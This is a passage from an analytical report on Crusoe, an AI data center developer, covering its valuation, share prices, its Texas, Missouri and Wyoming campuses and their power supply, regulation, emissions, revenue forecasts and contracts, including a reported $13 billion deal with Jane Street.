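Gornall and Strebulaev do this with a much wider range of outcomes and each company's real terms, which they took from legal filings. They assume the newest investors paid a fair price for their shares and the rights attached. Then they calculate what the whole company must be worth for that to be true, and how much of that value belongs to each class of share.

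In an earlier version of the paper, every company's valuation was too high. The final version covers 135 companies, 14 of which were valued at more than double their fair value. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56% on average. After the correction, almost half of the companies (65) were worth less than $1 billion. The terms that inflated the valuations included guaranteed returns for recent investors at a listing (15% of companies), vetoes over low-priced listings (24%), and seniority over all other investors (30%).

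If a company's reported valuation is 48% above fair value, correcting it lowers the figure by about a third. For example, a company reported at $1.48 billion would be worth $1 billion.

Lynch (2017), writing for Stanford's business school, describes the payments company Square as a test of the method. Square's last private round valued it at $6 billion and promised the new investors extra compensation if a listing went badly. The model's estimate was $2.2 billion. Square went public in 2015 at a value of $2.66 billion, not counting the money raised in the listing. The estimate was close, but this is only one case, and the market's view of Square could have changed between the round and the listing.

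The 48% is uncertain because it depends on assumptions about how widely a company's future value might vary and how likely it is to go public. A preference is worth more when a bad outcome is more likely, so more optimistic assumptions would produce a smaller gap. The terms may also never matter if a company succeeds. Lynch mentions that SpaceX, raising money in 2008 after several failed launches, promised its investors double their money back and the right to be paid first. SpaceX then did so well that the promise hardly mattered.

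Lynch reports that, according to the researchers, even sophisticated finance professionals treat a post-money valuation as fair value rather than as a convention. When American companies grant options, they get a separate appraisal of their ordinary shares for tax purposes, which is often well below the price of the preferred stock. Crusoe's appraisal is not public.

Gornall and Strebulaev published the final version in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2020. Its main result was close to that of the earlier draft, which covered 116 companies and found an average of about 50%. Naked Capitalism's *After We Amplified Warnings of Wildly Overvalued Unicorns, They Crash and Burn* (2025) treats the later failures of unicorns as a vindication. Those failures are weak support for the study, because it examined how a company's value is divided among its shares. It took the newest investors' price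 as given and did not test whether they had paid too much.

For the same reason, the study can't be used to judge whether $30.9 billion is too much to pay for an AI infrastructure company. Its average covers companies with very generous terms and others with mild ones, so dividing Crusoe's valuation by 1.48, which gives about $21 billion, isn't a sound way to estimate its fair value. Crusoe appears to have given its newest investors seniority, as 30% of the companies in the study did, but whether it gave them a guarantee or a veto is unknown. The valuation is probably above fair value, but the public terms are too incomplete to estimate by how much.

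### What buyers have paid for existing shares

Employees and early investors sometimes sell their shares privately, and the price gives another indication of a company's value. In November 2025, Crusoe was arranging for employees to sell about $120 million of shares at a valuation of around $13 billion, according to Gardizy, Mascarenhas and Muppidi in *OpenAI’s Data Center Partner Nears $120 Million Stock Sale For Its Employees*. Reuters' *‘Neocloud’ Crusoe nears stock sale for employees at $13 billion valuation* (2025) noted that this was 30% above the valuation in the Series E, which Crusoe had announced weeks earlier.

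Employees usually hold ordinary shares, so by the argument above they should have got less than the Series E price. But buyers who expect a company to grow quickly may care little about protection against a bad sale, and may pay extra for shares they couldn't get in the official round. The report relied on unnamed sources, though, and described a sale that was still being prepared.

Forge also estimates the price at which Crusoe shares would trade. On 3 November 2026 its estimate was $223.51, about 9% above the Series F price. Benzinga reported almost the same estimate, $224.54, for 23 August, before the round. Neither estimate deserves much weight. Forge describes trading in Crusoe as limited and warns that its estimates may rely on very few inputs. The 670% gain over the previous year that Benzinga reported is also misleading, because it starts from $29.17, the price investors first paid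 in April 2022.

Forge's page lists a valuation of $26.61 billion alongside the November estimate of $223.51 a share. That valuation is below $30.9 billion even though the share price is higher, apparently because Forge has not counted the shares issued since the Series E. Dividing $26.61 billion by $223.51 gives 119 million shares, the number Crusoe had after that round. With 150 million shares, the same price would give a valuation of about $33.5 billion.

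## Which large data centers is Crusoe building, for whom, and with what power?

The customers for Crusoe's five contracted campuses are Oracle, Microsoft, Google and, according to press reports, Meta. Only the Oracle campus seems to be running, so the September investors were paying largely for data centers that Crusoe had not finished.

### The five campuses

| Campus | Customer | Planned capacity | Power supply | Stage and dates |
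| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilene, Texas (first campus) | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1.2 GW, eight buildings | Grid, plus a 350 MW gas plant | Probably all running by November 2026 |
| Abilene, Texas (second campus) | Microsoft | 0.9 GW, two buildings | 900 MW plant on site | Under construction; first building due in mid-2027 |
| Armstrong County, Texas | Google | About 1 GW, six buildings | Grid and wind, plus a proposed 933 MW gas plant | Under construction; first phase due in 2027 |
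| Childress, Texas | Meta (reported) | 1.0 GW | Grid, plus solar and batteries | Construction due to begin in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Warrenton, Missouri | Meta (reported) | About 0.6 GW | Unclear | Early work in June 2026 |

Oracle leases the first Abilene campus and rents out the computing there to OpenAI. Lancium, a Texas energy company, owns the land, arranges the grid connection and manages the power supply. Crusoe (2026) described the same division of labor when it announced the Childress campus in July.

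Microsoft's campus is next to Oracle's, also on Lancium's land. Crusoe designed each of its two buildings to deliver 336 megawatts to the computers inside (Crusoe, 2026), more than three times as much as a building on Oracle's campus.

Crusoe is developing Google's campus near the small town of Claude. According to *Crusoe Goodnight Campus* by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, Crusoe applied for local tax relief in August 2024 and started construction in May 2025. Google did not announce a data center in the county until November 2025, as part of a $40 billion plan for Texas reported by The Texas Tribune. Crusoe then agreed to sell the project to Google, according to New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix*. Trinetti (2026), in *Google’s Goodnight Data Centers*, describes the financing as a synthetic lease led by Bank of America. In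 such a lease, the lenders usually hold legal title while the user controls the property and can buy it later. The buildings are effectively Google's, whereas Oracle is a tenant at Abilene.

*Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Meta had signed for about 1.6 GW at Childress and Warrenton. Crusoe has not named Meta as a customer, but a month later it announced 1.0 GW at Childress for an unnamed hyperscaler. If that customer is Meta, about 0.6 GW of the reported total would be at Warrenton.

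### How much is running?

Some published capacity figures give IT power, which reaches the chips, servers and network equipment, while others give total power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Crusoe calls the first two Abilene buildings "100 MW buildings", referring to their IT power. The campus figure of 1.2 GW is total power and averages 150 MW per building.

In June 2026, Crusoe said that two of Abilene's eight buildings were operational and the other six were under construction. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI data centers, estimated from a satellite image in *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* that four buildings were already running on 24 March. Crusoe and Epoch AI may define "operational" differently. Crusoe might count a building only once the customer has accepted all of it, while Epoch AI looks for physical signs of operation.

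Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on 1 November 2026, lists the campus as operational, with an estimated 824 megawatts of IT power. An earlier version estimated 412 megawatts, or 103 megawatts for each of the first four buildings, when workers were still fitting out buildings 5 to 8. The November figure is exactly twice the earlier total, which implies that all eight buildings are now running.

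Epoch AI infers power partly from the cooling equipment outside each building, which shows how much heat the building could shed but not whether Oracle has switched on every chip inside. Still, the estimate fits other evidence and Crusoe's schedule. Baxtel's *OpenAI*, a data center directory entry, also lists the site as fully operational, and Sacra had projected more than 700 megawatts by December. Crusoe's schedule had slipped. Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI Campus in Abilene Moves to Phase Two* gave mid-2026 for the last six buildings, but by March Crusoe was promising the end of the year.

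About 1.2 GW was probably running in early November, including cooling and losses. This estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

| Stage | Approximate capacity | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running | 1.2 GW | First Abilene campus |
| Under construction or close to it | 3.5 GW | The other four campuses |
| Contracted, site not identified | At least 1.3 GW | Crusoe Cloud and possibly new campuses |
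| In the pipeline without a contract | About 34 GW | Sites in negotiation or advanced development |

The five campuses add up to about 4.7 GW, nearly all of the 4.9 GW that Crusoe reported as contracted in June. The rest was presumably capacity for Crusoe Cloud, though the figures mix different measurements, so the difference is approximate. Crusoe reported more than 6 GW in September and repeated that figure in November without listing the sites behind the increase. The Jane Street contract, which became public in September, may explain part of the increase. By these figures, about a fifth of the contracted capacity is running.

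Crusoe's pipeline of more than 40 GW includes its contracted projects, but roughly 34 GW of it has no signed customer. Crusoe cites a McKinsey projection that AI will need 156 GW of data center capacity by 2030. If Crusoe built its whole pipeline by then, it would supply about a quarter of that capacity.

Carson Kearl, an analyst at the energy data firm Enverus, expects developers to cancel as much as 80% to 85% of proposed US data center projects, mainly because there won't be enough chips. Jean (2026), in *Partner Pulling Out Doesn’t Slow Huge 2.7GW Cheyenne Project Jade Data Center*, quotes Kearl as saying that most developers like Crusoe have not disclosed tenants "because they don’t have them, period". If Crusoe canceled the same share of its pipeline, 6 to 8 GW would remain, which is not much more than it already has under contract. Crusoe may do better than average because it has built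 a large campus and has four hyperscalers as customers.

### The expansion OpenAI turned down

Crusoe has lost the customer or the role it expected on two of its projects. OpenAI and Oracle had planned to expand the Abilene site beyond its eight buildings, but OpenAI said in March 2026 that it had dropped the plan. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, wrote that the company "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". OpenAI had more than half a dozen other American sites in development, including one in Wisconsin with Oracle.

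Microsoft took the expansion after OpenAI withdrew in March. Crusoe announced the two-building Microsoft campus on 27 March, according to O'Brien's *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (2026). ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026), summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, puts Microsoft's lease at about 700 megawatts. That is close to the 672 megawatts of IT power that Crusoe plans for the two buildings, so the 700-megawatt lease and the 900 megawatts in Crusoe's announcement probably refer to the same project.

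Crusoe lost little time because Microsoft was willing to commit to hundreds of megawatts within weeks of OpenAI's withdrawal, and the talks had probably started earlier. It is harder to tell what the switch cost Crusoe because the rent is not public. A developer that has just lost an expected tenant may have to accept a lower price or do more of the work. For example, Microsoft's campus comes with a new 900-megawatt power plant, but nobody has disclosed whether OpenAI's version had one.

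### The Wyoming project

In July 2025, Crusoe and Tallgrass, an energy company backed by the investment firm Blackstone, announced a 1.8 GW campus near Cheyenne, Wyoming, called Project Jade. Tallgrass would build the power plant, and Crusoe would build the data center for a customer that neither company named. They later raised the planned capacity to 2.7 GW and said the campus could eventually reach 10 GW.

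On 9 June 2026, the day it announced its 4.9 GW of contracts, Crusoe told Bloomberg that it had "paused its development activities" in Wyoming at its customer's request (Bloomberg Law, *Crusoe Touts 5 Gigawatts of Data Centers, Pauses Wyoming Site*, 2026). Crusoe's list of contracted campuses that day did not include Wyoming.

Crusoe's partners said work on the project had never paused. Tallgrass officials told Jean that Crusoe had left about two months earlier and that Tallgrass was now dealing directly with the same customer. Black Hills, the parent of the local utility, said the customer had already put up more than $200 million toward generating equipment. Both companies had a reason to reassure investors and local officials, but Black Hills gave a specific sum, and a customer would be unlikely to pay that much for a project it was abandoning.

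Collins (2026) gave another account in *Crusoe claimed it “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center*. According to the headline, Crusoe paused after failing to win customers including Google, but according to the subheading, Google pressed it to pause. These explanations differ, since Google could hardly have pressed Crusoe to pause unless Google was already involved.

In November Google bought the Project Jade site from Crusoe. The price is undisclosed, according to Авдеев's *Google купила у Crusoe площадку Project Jade для ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Google plans to spend $17 billion on its first Wyoming data center, a 702 MW facility, according to MATR's *Google Commits $17 Billion to Wyoming Data Center Expansion* (2026). That is well under half of the 1.8 GW originally planned, although Google could add to it later.

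Google was probably the unnamed customer from the start, because Tallgrass said in June that the customer had not changed. If so, Google wanted the site and the power but did not want Crusoe to build there, which would help explain why Crusoe's work stopped while everyone else's continued. None of the companies has confirmed this, and Crusoe did not answer Jean's questions about why it left.

Crusoe had set out to build the data center, and in June it still described its work as paused. But it now presents the sale as the successful end of its "pre-development work", which included choosing the site, getting government approvals and planning the power supply. Crusoe did do that work, and Google presumably paid for it.

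Both cases suggest strong demand for sites with power on the way, because when one large customer gave up such a site, another took it. The cases are less encouraging about Crusoe's bargaining position, because only a handful of companies can sign for hundreds of megawatts at once, and they have many sites to choose from, as OpenAI did. Google has taken control of two sites that Crusoe started, in Wyoming and in Armstrong County, and kept Crusoe as the developer at only one of them. A customer with Google's money and experience may value Crusoe mostly for finding land and power early.

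At Abilene and Childress, Lancium owns the land and secures the grid connection. Crusoe's main advantage there is how fast it can build. It would be in a stronger position if it controlled the power, which is the scarcest resource.

### Why Crusoe builds its own power plants

Before a campus this large can connect to the grid, the utility has to study whether its lines can carry the load, and it may then need to build substations or transmission lines. In busy areas this can take years. A developer can instead install generators on the site during construction and start the data center before the grid connection is ready. The industry calls this on-site power "behind-the-meter" because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter.

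The largest gas turbines have long waiting lists, so Crusoe buys many smaller machines. For the Armstrong County plant it proposed 20 turbines of about 47 megawatts each, built by two smaller manufacturers around a GE Vernova design derived from a jet engine. It also agreed to buy gas engines from Bergen Engines. Power Online's *Bergen Engines Signs Approx. 750MW U.S. Power Agreement With Crusoe* (2026) lists 438 megawatts under contract and 310 megawatts under a letter of intent, which is usually not binding. Using small machines also lets a campus start operating with the first few, and if one fails, the campus loses only a small part of its supply.

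A site that depends on its own plant needs spare generators, because some will always be out for maintenance. Microsoft's two buildings will use 672 megawatts for computing, and the plant can produce 900. The remaining 228 megawatts have to cover cooling, electrical losses and any reserve. Crusoe is adding batteries, which can respond faster than an engine when demand jumps.

On-site power is also expensive. Kearl told Jean that it costs more than $100 per megawatt-hour, and around $150 with carbon capture. A 900 megawatt campus running at full power uses about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so every extra $10 per megawatt-hour adds about $79 million to the annual bill. Customers may still think this worthwhile, because a campus earns nothing while it waits for electricity, and Epoch AI estimates that the first Abilene campus and its chips cost $31.2 billion.

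Crusoe's power supply varies by site. Childress will get its main supply from the grid, with solar panels and batteries on site. Cleanview reports that the first four buildings in Armstrong County will run on grid power, while buildings 5 and 6 will have no grid connection and will depend entirely on the gas turbines. The turbines would also back up building 4 to reduce the load on the grid. Cleanview takes this as a sign that the local utility can't supply the whole campus.

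Large data centers can also disrupt the grid. When the voltage dips briefly, their protective equipment may switch the whole load to backup power at once, leaving the grid with a sudden surplus of electricity. Grid operators therefore want data centers to "ride through" short dips without disconnecting. In July 2026 Crusoe arranged to install 5 GW of backup systems from ON.energy on several campuses, about equal to its total contracted capacity at the time. Crusoe's lawyers, Latham & Watkins, say in *Latham Advises Crusoe on Partnership With ON.energy to Power AI infrastructure* (2026) that the equipment meets the standards proposed by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state.

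### Texas's law on large power users

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, as data centers were asking for more power than the state's grid could easily provide. The law sets rules for new users of 75 megawatts or more. One rule requires state approval before one of these users can pair with a power plant that already supplies the grid. Without a review, a data center could tie up electricity that other customers relied on.

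Google's campus was an early test. The state's Public Utility Commission approved two loads there, of 265 and 260 megawatts, which the campus can offset against the output of Goodnight I, an existing 265.5 megawatt wind farm. Trinetti explains that ERCOT bills the arrangement on the difference between what the wind farm generates and what the data center uses. The applicants told the commission that it had never been asked to judge such a case before. (Cleanview places the campus on a neighboring grid, the Southwest Power Pool, but ERCOT's role in the approvals suggests that this is a mistake.)

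In return for the approval, ERCOT can order either load to shut down within 30 minutes when the grid is short of power. Many large users get paid for agreeing to switch off in an emergency, but these two cannot sell that service.

A 30-minute warning is enough to save a training run, but the interruption would still be costly. The campus can avoid the interruption by switching to backup power. Crusoe plans 173 diesel generators with a combined capacity of 519 megawatts, nearly matching the 525 megawatts of approved grid load. Google could therefore obey a shutdown order and keep its computers running. This would help other electricity users during an emergency, but it would expose people living near the generators to diesel exhaust.

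The law doesn't seem to have slowed Crusoe much so far. It and newer restrictions may matter more for the uncontracted sites in the pipeline. In *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*, Industrial Info Resources says it expects a new Texas moratorium on data center approvals to have little effect on construction already under way. Projects that still need approval would be more exposed.

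### Emissions and air permits

Crusoe's original climate argument was that its generators were cleaner than a flare. That argument does not apply to a new gas plant at a data center, because the plant burns gas that nobody would otherwise have flared.

At full output, the 933 megawatt plant in Armstrong County would burn roughly 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, about 20 times as much as Crusoe was taking from oil fields in 2022. It would emit around 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as 900,000 cars. These rough estimates assume typical efficiency for turbines of this type and leave out methane that leaks from the wells and pipelines supplying the plant.

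The plant might never run that hard. Developers usually apply for permits that cover the most they might ever need to emit, and actual use can be much lower. Google told Cleanview that it had not agreed to buy power from the plant, and a person familiar with the talks said Google and Crusoe were still negotiating how much Google would use. But Crusoe's permit application describes the turbines as "intending to operate at full load at all times". Trinetti reports that the project has also booked firm space on a gas pipeline from December 2026, which suggests that its developers expect to use the plant.

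The plant needs an air pollution permit from Texas regulators before it can run. Gas turbines produce nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and Crusoe must show that it will use the best available controls. It applied in January 2026. The permit was still unresolved in late September, according to Trinetti, although buildings 5 and 6 were under construction and have no other source of power. If the permit comes late or with strict limits, Google may have finished buildings it can't use.

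Accounts of the power supply at the first Abilene campus differ. Converge Digest called the campus "powered by West Texas wind energy", which is misleading because wind provides only part of the supply. Oracle has described the 350 megawatt gas plant as a backup for a campus that draws mainly on the grid, where nearby wind farms supply some of the electricity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a visit in 2025, "We're burning gas to run this data center." Epoch AI's account from spring 2026 supports a mixture of on-site gas and grid power.

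Even in a strong wind, Google's wind farm produces only half of the 525 megawatts the campus can draw from the grid. If it averages 40% of its maximum output, a reasonable figure for the Texas Panhandle, it would cover about a fifth of that load over a year. The wind farm was already running, so pairing it with a data center adds no new clean power to the grid.

Crusoe replies that its sites also use renewables and batteries. Childress is to have solar power and storage, and in March 2026 Crusoe agreed to buy 12 gigawatt-hours of iron-air batteries from Form Energy, enough to meet the first Abilene campus's full demand for ten hours. TheEnergyMag's *Crusoe Plans $1B Texas AI Data Center Expansion, Pursues Nuclear Power* (2026) reports that the company is also interested in nuclear power, which could not replace much gas for years. These plans would reduce emissions compared with running everything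 on gas. But two of the five campuses have gas plants, built or planned, with capacity close to their full computing load, if the Microsoft plant burns gas. Crusoe's March announcement didn't name that plant's fuel, but gas seems very likely because few other sources could supply 900 megawatts around the clock by 2027.

Crusoe's most ambitious power plan involved carbon capture in Wyoming. It combined fuel cells, grid power and gas turbines, and Tallgrass would eventually store the carbon dioxide underground. Google now has the site, and Walter (2026), in *Investing in Wyoming’s infrastructure, energy and workforce*, says Google will use carbon capture there. Bleizeffer (2026), in *Google commits to spending $17B on AI data centers in Wyoming*, treats this as a promise. If it works, Crusoe can claim some credit for the plan, but the result will depend on Google and Tallgrass.

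### Taxes, jobs and water

Armstrong County gave Crusoe a tax abatement, an agreement to charge less property tax for a number of years, as local governments often do for data center developers. The original application described a $29 billion campus in a county of around 2,000 residents. Even a heavily discounted tax bill could bring the county more than it has ever collected, which makes the deal hard to refuse and makes it hard to tell how much of the discount was necessary. The county later renegotiated the concessions, according to Trinetti, so it evidently had some bargaining power once construction was under way.

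Crusoe estimates that its first eight buildings in Abilene will generate property tax equal to up to 32% of what the city budgeted for 2025 and up to 25% of what Taylor County budgeted. These are best-case figures, and they don't show how much tax the city and county gave up, which residents would need to know to judge the deal.

The campuses employ far more people during construction than afterwards. Converge Digest expected nearly 5,000 workers at the peak of the Abilene project. At Childress, Crusoe promises thousands of construction jobs but only a little over 100 permanent ones, about one for every 10 megawatts. Towns have to house the builders for a few years and then adjust when they leave. In Cheyenne, the Wyoming project's developers offered $2.9 million for affordable housing and planned to use local hotels and rentals instead of temporary worker camps.

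Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water, which worries people in dry regions. Crusoe's newer campuses circulate the same liquid in a closed loop. In Wyoming, company officials told the county that filling the system would take as much water as 20 households use, and that running it would take as much as about three households use in a year. These figures cover only the cooling of the computers, and a power plant may also need water. Trinetti lists water as an unresolved constraint on the Armstrong County gas plant.

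## What does Crusoe earn, and how firm are its contracts?

In September 2026, Crusoe reported more than $140 billion in signed contracts, while its last known forecast for 2026 revenue was about $2.2 billion. Most of its contracted capacity is in data centers it has not finished, and customers generally start paying only when they can use what they ordered.

### Revenue so far

Crusoe is private and does not publish accounts, so its revenue figures come from outside estimates and from forecasts that reached the press. *Crusoe seeks US$1B at US$10B valuation for more data centres* (Hemmadi, 2025) puts 2024 revenue at $250 million, citing people who spoke to The Information. *Unmentioned Stargate partner* (Asplund) gives Sacra's similar estimate of $276 million, up 82% from 2023.

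Early in 2025, Crusoe expected revenue of $998 million for the year, which Asplund breaks down into $887 million from the AI cloud, $100 million from bitcoin mining and $11 million in rent from Oracle at Abilene. By August, The Information's sources put the forecast at $500 million, about half the earlier figure.

| Year | Revenue | Type of figure | Source and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $250 million | Press report | The Information's sources, August 2025 |
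| 2024 | $276 million | Outside estimate | Sacra, early 2025 |
| 2025 | $998 million | Crusoe's forecast | Sacra, early 2025 |
| 2025 | $500 million | Crusoe's forecast | The Information's sources, August 2025 |
| 2026 | $2.2 billion | Crusoe's forecast | The Information's sources, August 2025 |

The sale of the mining business explains at most $100 million of the drop, so Crusoe must have cut its cloud forecast by several hundred million dollars. The original forecast of $887 million was very ambitious, at seven times the roughly $124 million that Sacra estimates the cloud earned in 2024.

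Crusoe does not seem to have released its actual revenue for 2025, and no profit or loss for any year is public. According to Sacra, the company reported in February 2026 that its cloud's annual recurring revenue had grown by 150% during 2025. Annual recurring revenue is the current rate of income from continuing customers, scaled up to a full year, so it differs from what a company earned in the year. If cloud revenue had grown at the same rate, it would have risen from $124 million to about $310 million. Total revenue for 2025 was therefore probably closer to $500 million than to $998 million, and may have been lower than both.

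Under the 2026 forecast, revenue would more than quadruple in a year. Abilene was to bring in about $250 million of that revenue, and most of the remaining nearly $2 billion would presumably come from the cloud business. An Nvidia H100 rented around the clock at $2.20 an hour earns about $19,000 a year, so $2 billion would take roughly 100,000 of them. Newer chips rent for more, so Crusoe would need fewer of those. Crusoe has not published how many chips it owns.

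Crusoe made that forecast before it announced its campuses for Microsoft and the unnamed customer at Childress, and before the Jane Street contract became public. None of these deals was likely to add much revenue in 2026, because the Microsoft buildings open in 2027 at the earliest and nobody has disclosed when Jane Street's service begins.

### Rent from buildings and rent from chips

Crusoe rents buildings to tenants such as Oracle, and chips to Crusoe Cloud customers. The building leases run for 15 years and are "triple net", according to Sacra, which means the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Increases in those costs therefore don't reduce the landlord's income. After construction, Crusoe's main cost is repaying the money it borrowed to build. Its partners own part of the Abilene buildings and receive some of the rent.

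Leases like this usually bring in very roughly $1 million to $2 million a year per megawatt of computing power. Chip rental brings in much more because the customer also pays for the chips. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared prices at several AI cloud companies and found that they depend heavily on how long the customer commits.

| Customer's commitment | Contracts compared | Revenue per megawatt per year |
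| --- | --- | --- |
| Three to six months | CoreWeave's short contracts | About $40 million |
| An initial period, then 90 days' notice | SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google, as estimated by HSBC | $22 million to $50 million |
| Three years | IREN's recent contracts | Over $20 million |
| Five years | IREN's contracts with Microsoft and Nvidia, and Nscale's average | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |

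Customers pay higher prices on short contracts for the freedom to leave sooner, and suppliers accept lower prices on long ones because the income is more certain and they can borrow against it.

Providing chips brings in more revenue but also costs much more. Cape Fear Advisors puts the cost of building and equipping a data center at $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt a year, spread over five years. The cheapest five-year contract in the comparison, at $9.7 million, might not cover that, and the owner also has to pay for electricity, staff and interest. The highest-priced one leaves a good margin.

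Nobody knows what a second customer will pay for the old chips after the five years, and that price matters a lot for both. Sacra reports that the H100 rented for as much as $8 an hour during the shortage of early 2023, and that Crusoe later charged $2 to $3 for on-demand GPUs. The high prices for short contracts in 2026 show that rents can also rise when chips are scarce. A landlord with a 15-year lease avoids this risk, because the tenant owns the chips.

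Crusoe is also trying to earn more from each chip by selling software services that run on it. *Crusoe launches cloud product to take on hyperscalers* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a product that lets companies such as Cursor run their own customized models on Crusoe's cloud. Such services usually have higher margins than chip rental. They also put Crusoe in competition with OpenAI, which Albergotti calls "perhaps its most important partner", because a company that runs its own model has less need to buy access to OpenAI's.

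A week after the funding announcement, Crusoe signed a contract of this kind with Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company that Mira Murati founded. It is worth $65 million a year, according to 金融界's *Crusoe与Thinking Machines签6500万美元年度算力合同* (2026). Crusoe will run the company's models on Nvidia B200 chips, and its engineers will tune the software for efficiency. The contract is substantial for a business that earned perhaps $300 million in 2025, but Jane Street's is reportedly worth 40 times as much per year.

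### The $140 billion in contracts

Dina reported the more than $140 billion from Crusoe's statement of 17 September, in which the company calls it "total contracted value". This is the money that Crusoe's signed contracts should bring in over their full terms. A company can count a contract as revenue only as it provides the service, so a 15-year lease signed today adds its full value to the contract total immediately but may add nothing to revenue until the building opens.

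Crusoe will also have to spend part of the total on construction, chips, electricity and interest. CoreWeave ended 2025 with $66.8 billion of contracted future revenue but lost $1.17 billion that year on revenue of $5.13 billion, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025* (2026). Crusoe may be losing money too, because fast-growing companies in this business have to pay for equipment well before it earns back its cost.

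**Worked example.** Suppose the whole $140 billion came from 15-year contracts with equal yearly payments, and that Crusoe had finished every data center:

$140 billion ÷ 15 years = about $9.3 billion a year

That is more than four times the revenue forecast for 2026. Actual payments would vary more from year to year. Long leases often include a yearly increase, and at 3%, income would rise from about $7.5 billion in the first year to about $11.4 billion in the last. Some contracts are also much shorter than 15 years. If the total includes Jane Street's $13 billion over five years and everything else runs for 15, yearly income would be about $11.1 billion for the first five years and $8.5 billion after that.

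Crusoe would reach those levels gradually, as each building opened. A delay normally postpones the income without reducing the total, because the lease term starts when the tenant gets the building. But Crusoe has to pay interest on its construction loans in the meantime.

"Total contracted value" has no standard definition. Accounting rules require listed companies to report the value of their unfinished customer contracts, and auditors check the figure. Crusoe has not published how it calculates its figure. It may include all the rent from buildings it only partly owns, or electricity costs that it passes on to tenants.

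Crusoe's contract total could also include optional extensions that customers may not take. Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) describes another former bitcoin miner's lease, which is worth at least $9.8 billion over 15 years, or $25.1 billion if the tenant takes all three five-year extensions. If extensions made up the same share of Crusoe's total, only about $55 billion of it would be firm.

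The size of the figure suggests that Crusoe has not done this, at least not for most of its contracts. Dividing $140 billion by the roughly 6,000 megawatts Crusoe had under contract in September gives about $23 million per megawatt. Over 15 years, that is $1.6 million a year, a normal rent for a building. Over 30 years, it would be less than $0.8 million a year, which would be cheap.

The same division shows that most of the capacity must be leased buildings. If Crusoe had rented out chips on all 6 GW at the five-year prices that Cape Fear Advisors found, its contracts would be worth roughly $290 billion to $560 billion. This check is rough, partly because Google is buying the Armstrong County campus, so Crusoe's income there may be a purchase price or fees instead of 15 years of rent.

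Most of Crusoe's total contract value is recent, so there has been little time to see whether those contracts will work out as planned. According to Sacra, Crusoe reported adding about 17 times as much contract value in 2025 as in 2024, but it did not publish the underlying amounts.

### The Jane Street contract

On 3 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Jane Street had agreed to pay Crusoe about $13 billion over five years. Jane Street will use Crusoe's GPUs to train and run AI models, which trading firms use to predict prices and manage risk.

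The contract averages $2.6 billion a year, which is more than Crusoe's forecast revenue for 2026. This one customer could therefore more than double the company's revenue.

The $13 billion figure comes from unnamed people, and neither company had confirmed it when The Next Web published *Jane Street signs $13bn five-year AI cloud deal with Crusoe*. It is consistent with an earlier Bloomberg report that Crusoe was seeking a loan for chips with its Jane Street contracts as collateral. The companies have not disclosed which chips Jane Street will get, where they will be or when they will be ready.

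Cape Fear Advisors collected five-year prices of $9.7 million to $18.7 million per megawatt a year. At those prices, $2.6 billion a year would pay for about 140 to 270 megawatts. That would be a small part of the 1.3 GW or more that Crusoe has under contract outside its five known campuses, so Crusoe probably has other large contracts that it has not announced.

Jane Street, a trading firm, has been buying large amounts of computing power for some time. It has its own data center in Texas with about 4,000 GPUs, and it has committed $6 billion to CoreWeave, in which it also invested $1 billion. The Next Web notes that nobody has disclosed whether Jane Street is getting shares in Crusoe as part of the new contract.

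Jane Street can afford the payments now. Its trading revenue was $39.6 billion in 2025, more than any Wall Street bank's, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). The Crusoe contract would take about 7% of that each year. But 2025 was a record year, and the firm made $15.5 billion of that revenue in the last quarter. Trading income can fall quickly, while the payments to Crusoe presumably stay the same.

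Some of Jane Street's income also comes from stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic and CoreWeave, as Sen reported for Reuters in May 2026. A fall in AI share prices would hurt the firm at the same time as many of Crusoe's other customers. But Sen notes that trading firms tend to do well when markets are volatile, so Jane Street might make money in a crash that ruined an AI startup. This makes it a safer customer than most young AI companies, though its income is less steady than Microsoft's or Google's.

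The contract would be about 9% of Crusoe's $140 billion long-term total, but around a quarter of its yearly income once everything is running. Its share of income would be larger before the big campuses open. When the contract ends, Crusoe will have to find another customer for five-year-old chips or buy new ones.

### Can customers leave?

None of Crusoe's large contracts is public, so outsiders don't know what deadlines it has to meet or when a customer can cancel. Contracts for new data centers usually set a delivery date. If the developer misses it, the tenant often gets free or cheaper rent, and may have the right to cancel after a long delay. A tenant that leaves a finished building early normally has to pay most of the remaining rent, because banks would not otherwise finance the construction.

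If Crusoe's contracts follow this pattern, its income from finished buildings is fairly safe. For the roughly four-fifths of its contracted capacity that is not yet running, the immediate risk is late delivery. There is no sign that Oracle tried to cancel or demanded compensation over the delays at Abilene, and it may be less strict with a supplier when data centers are scarce. The risk is greater at Google's campus, where two buildings will have no power if the gas plant does not get its air permit.

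The customers' changes of plan at Abilene and in Wyoming show that a project can be well advanced before the customer is firmly committed. That is a reason to give Crusoe's uncontracted pipeline much less weight than its contracts. The changes don't show that a customer can easily break a signed lease. OpenAI dropped an expansion that Crusoe had never announced as a signed contract, and Crusoe apparently left Wyoming out of its contracted total.

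Chip rental customers can leave more easily than building tenants. Those who pay by the hour can stop at any time, and reserved contracts run for six months to three years, according to Sacra. Jane Street reportedly agreed to five years, which is long for this business. Crusoe will have to renew or replace most of its smaller cloud contracts several times during a single building lease.

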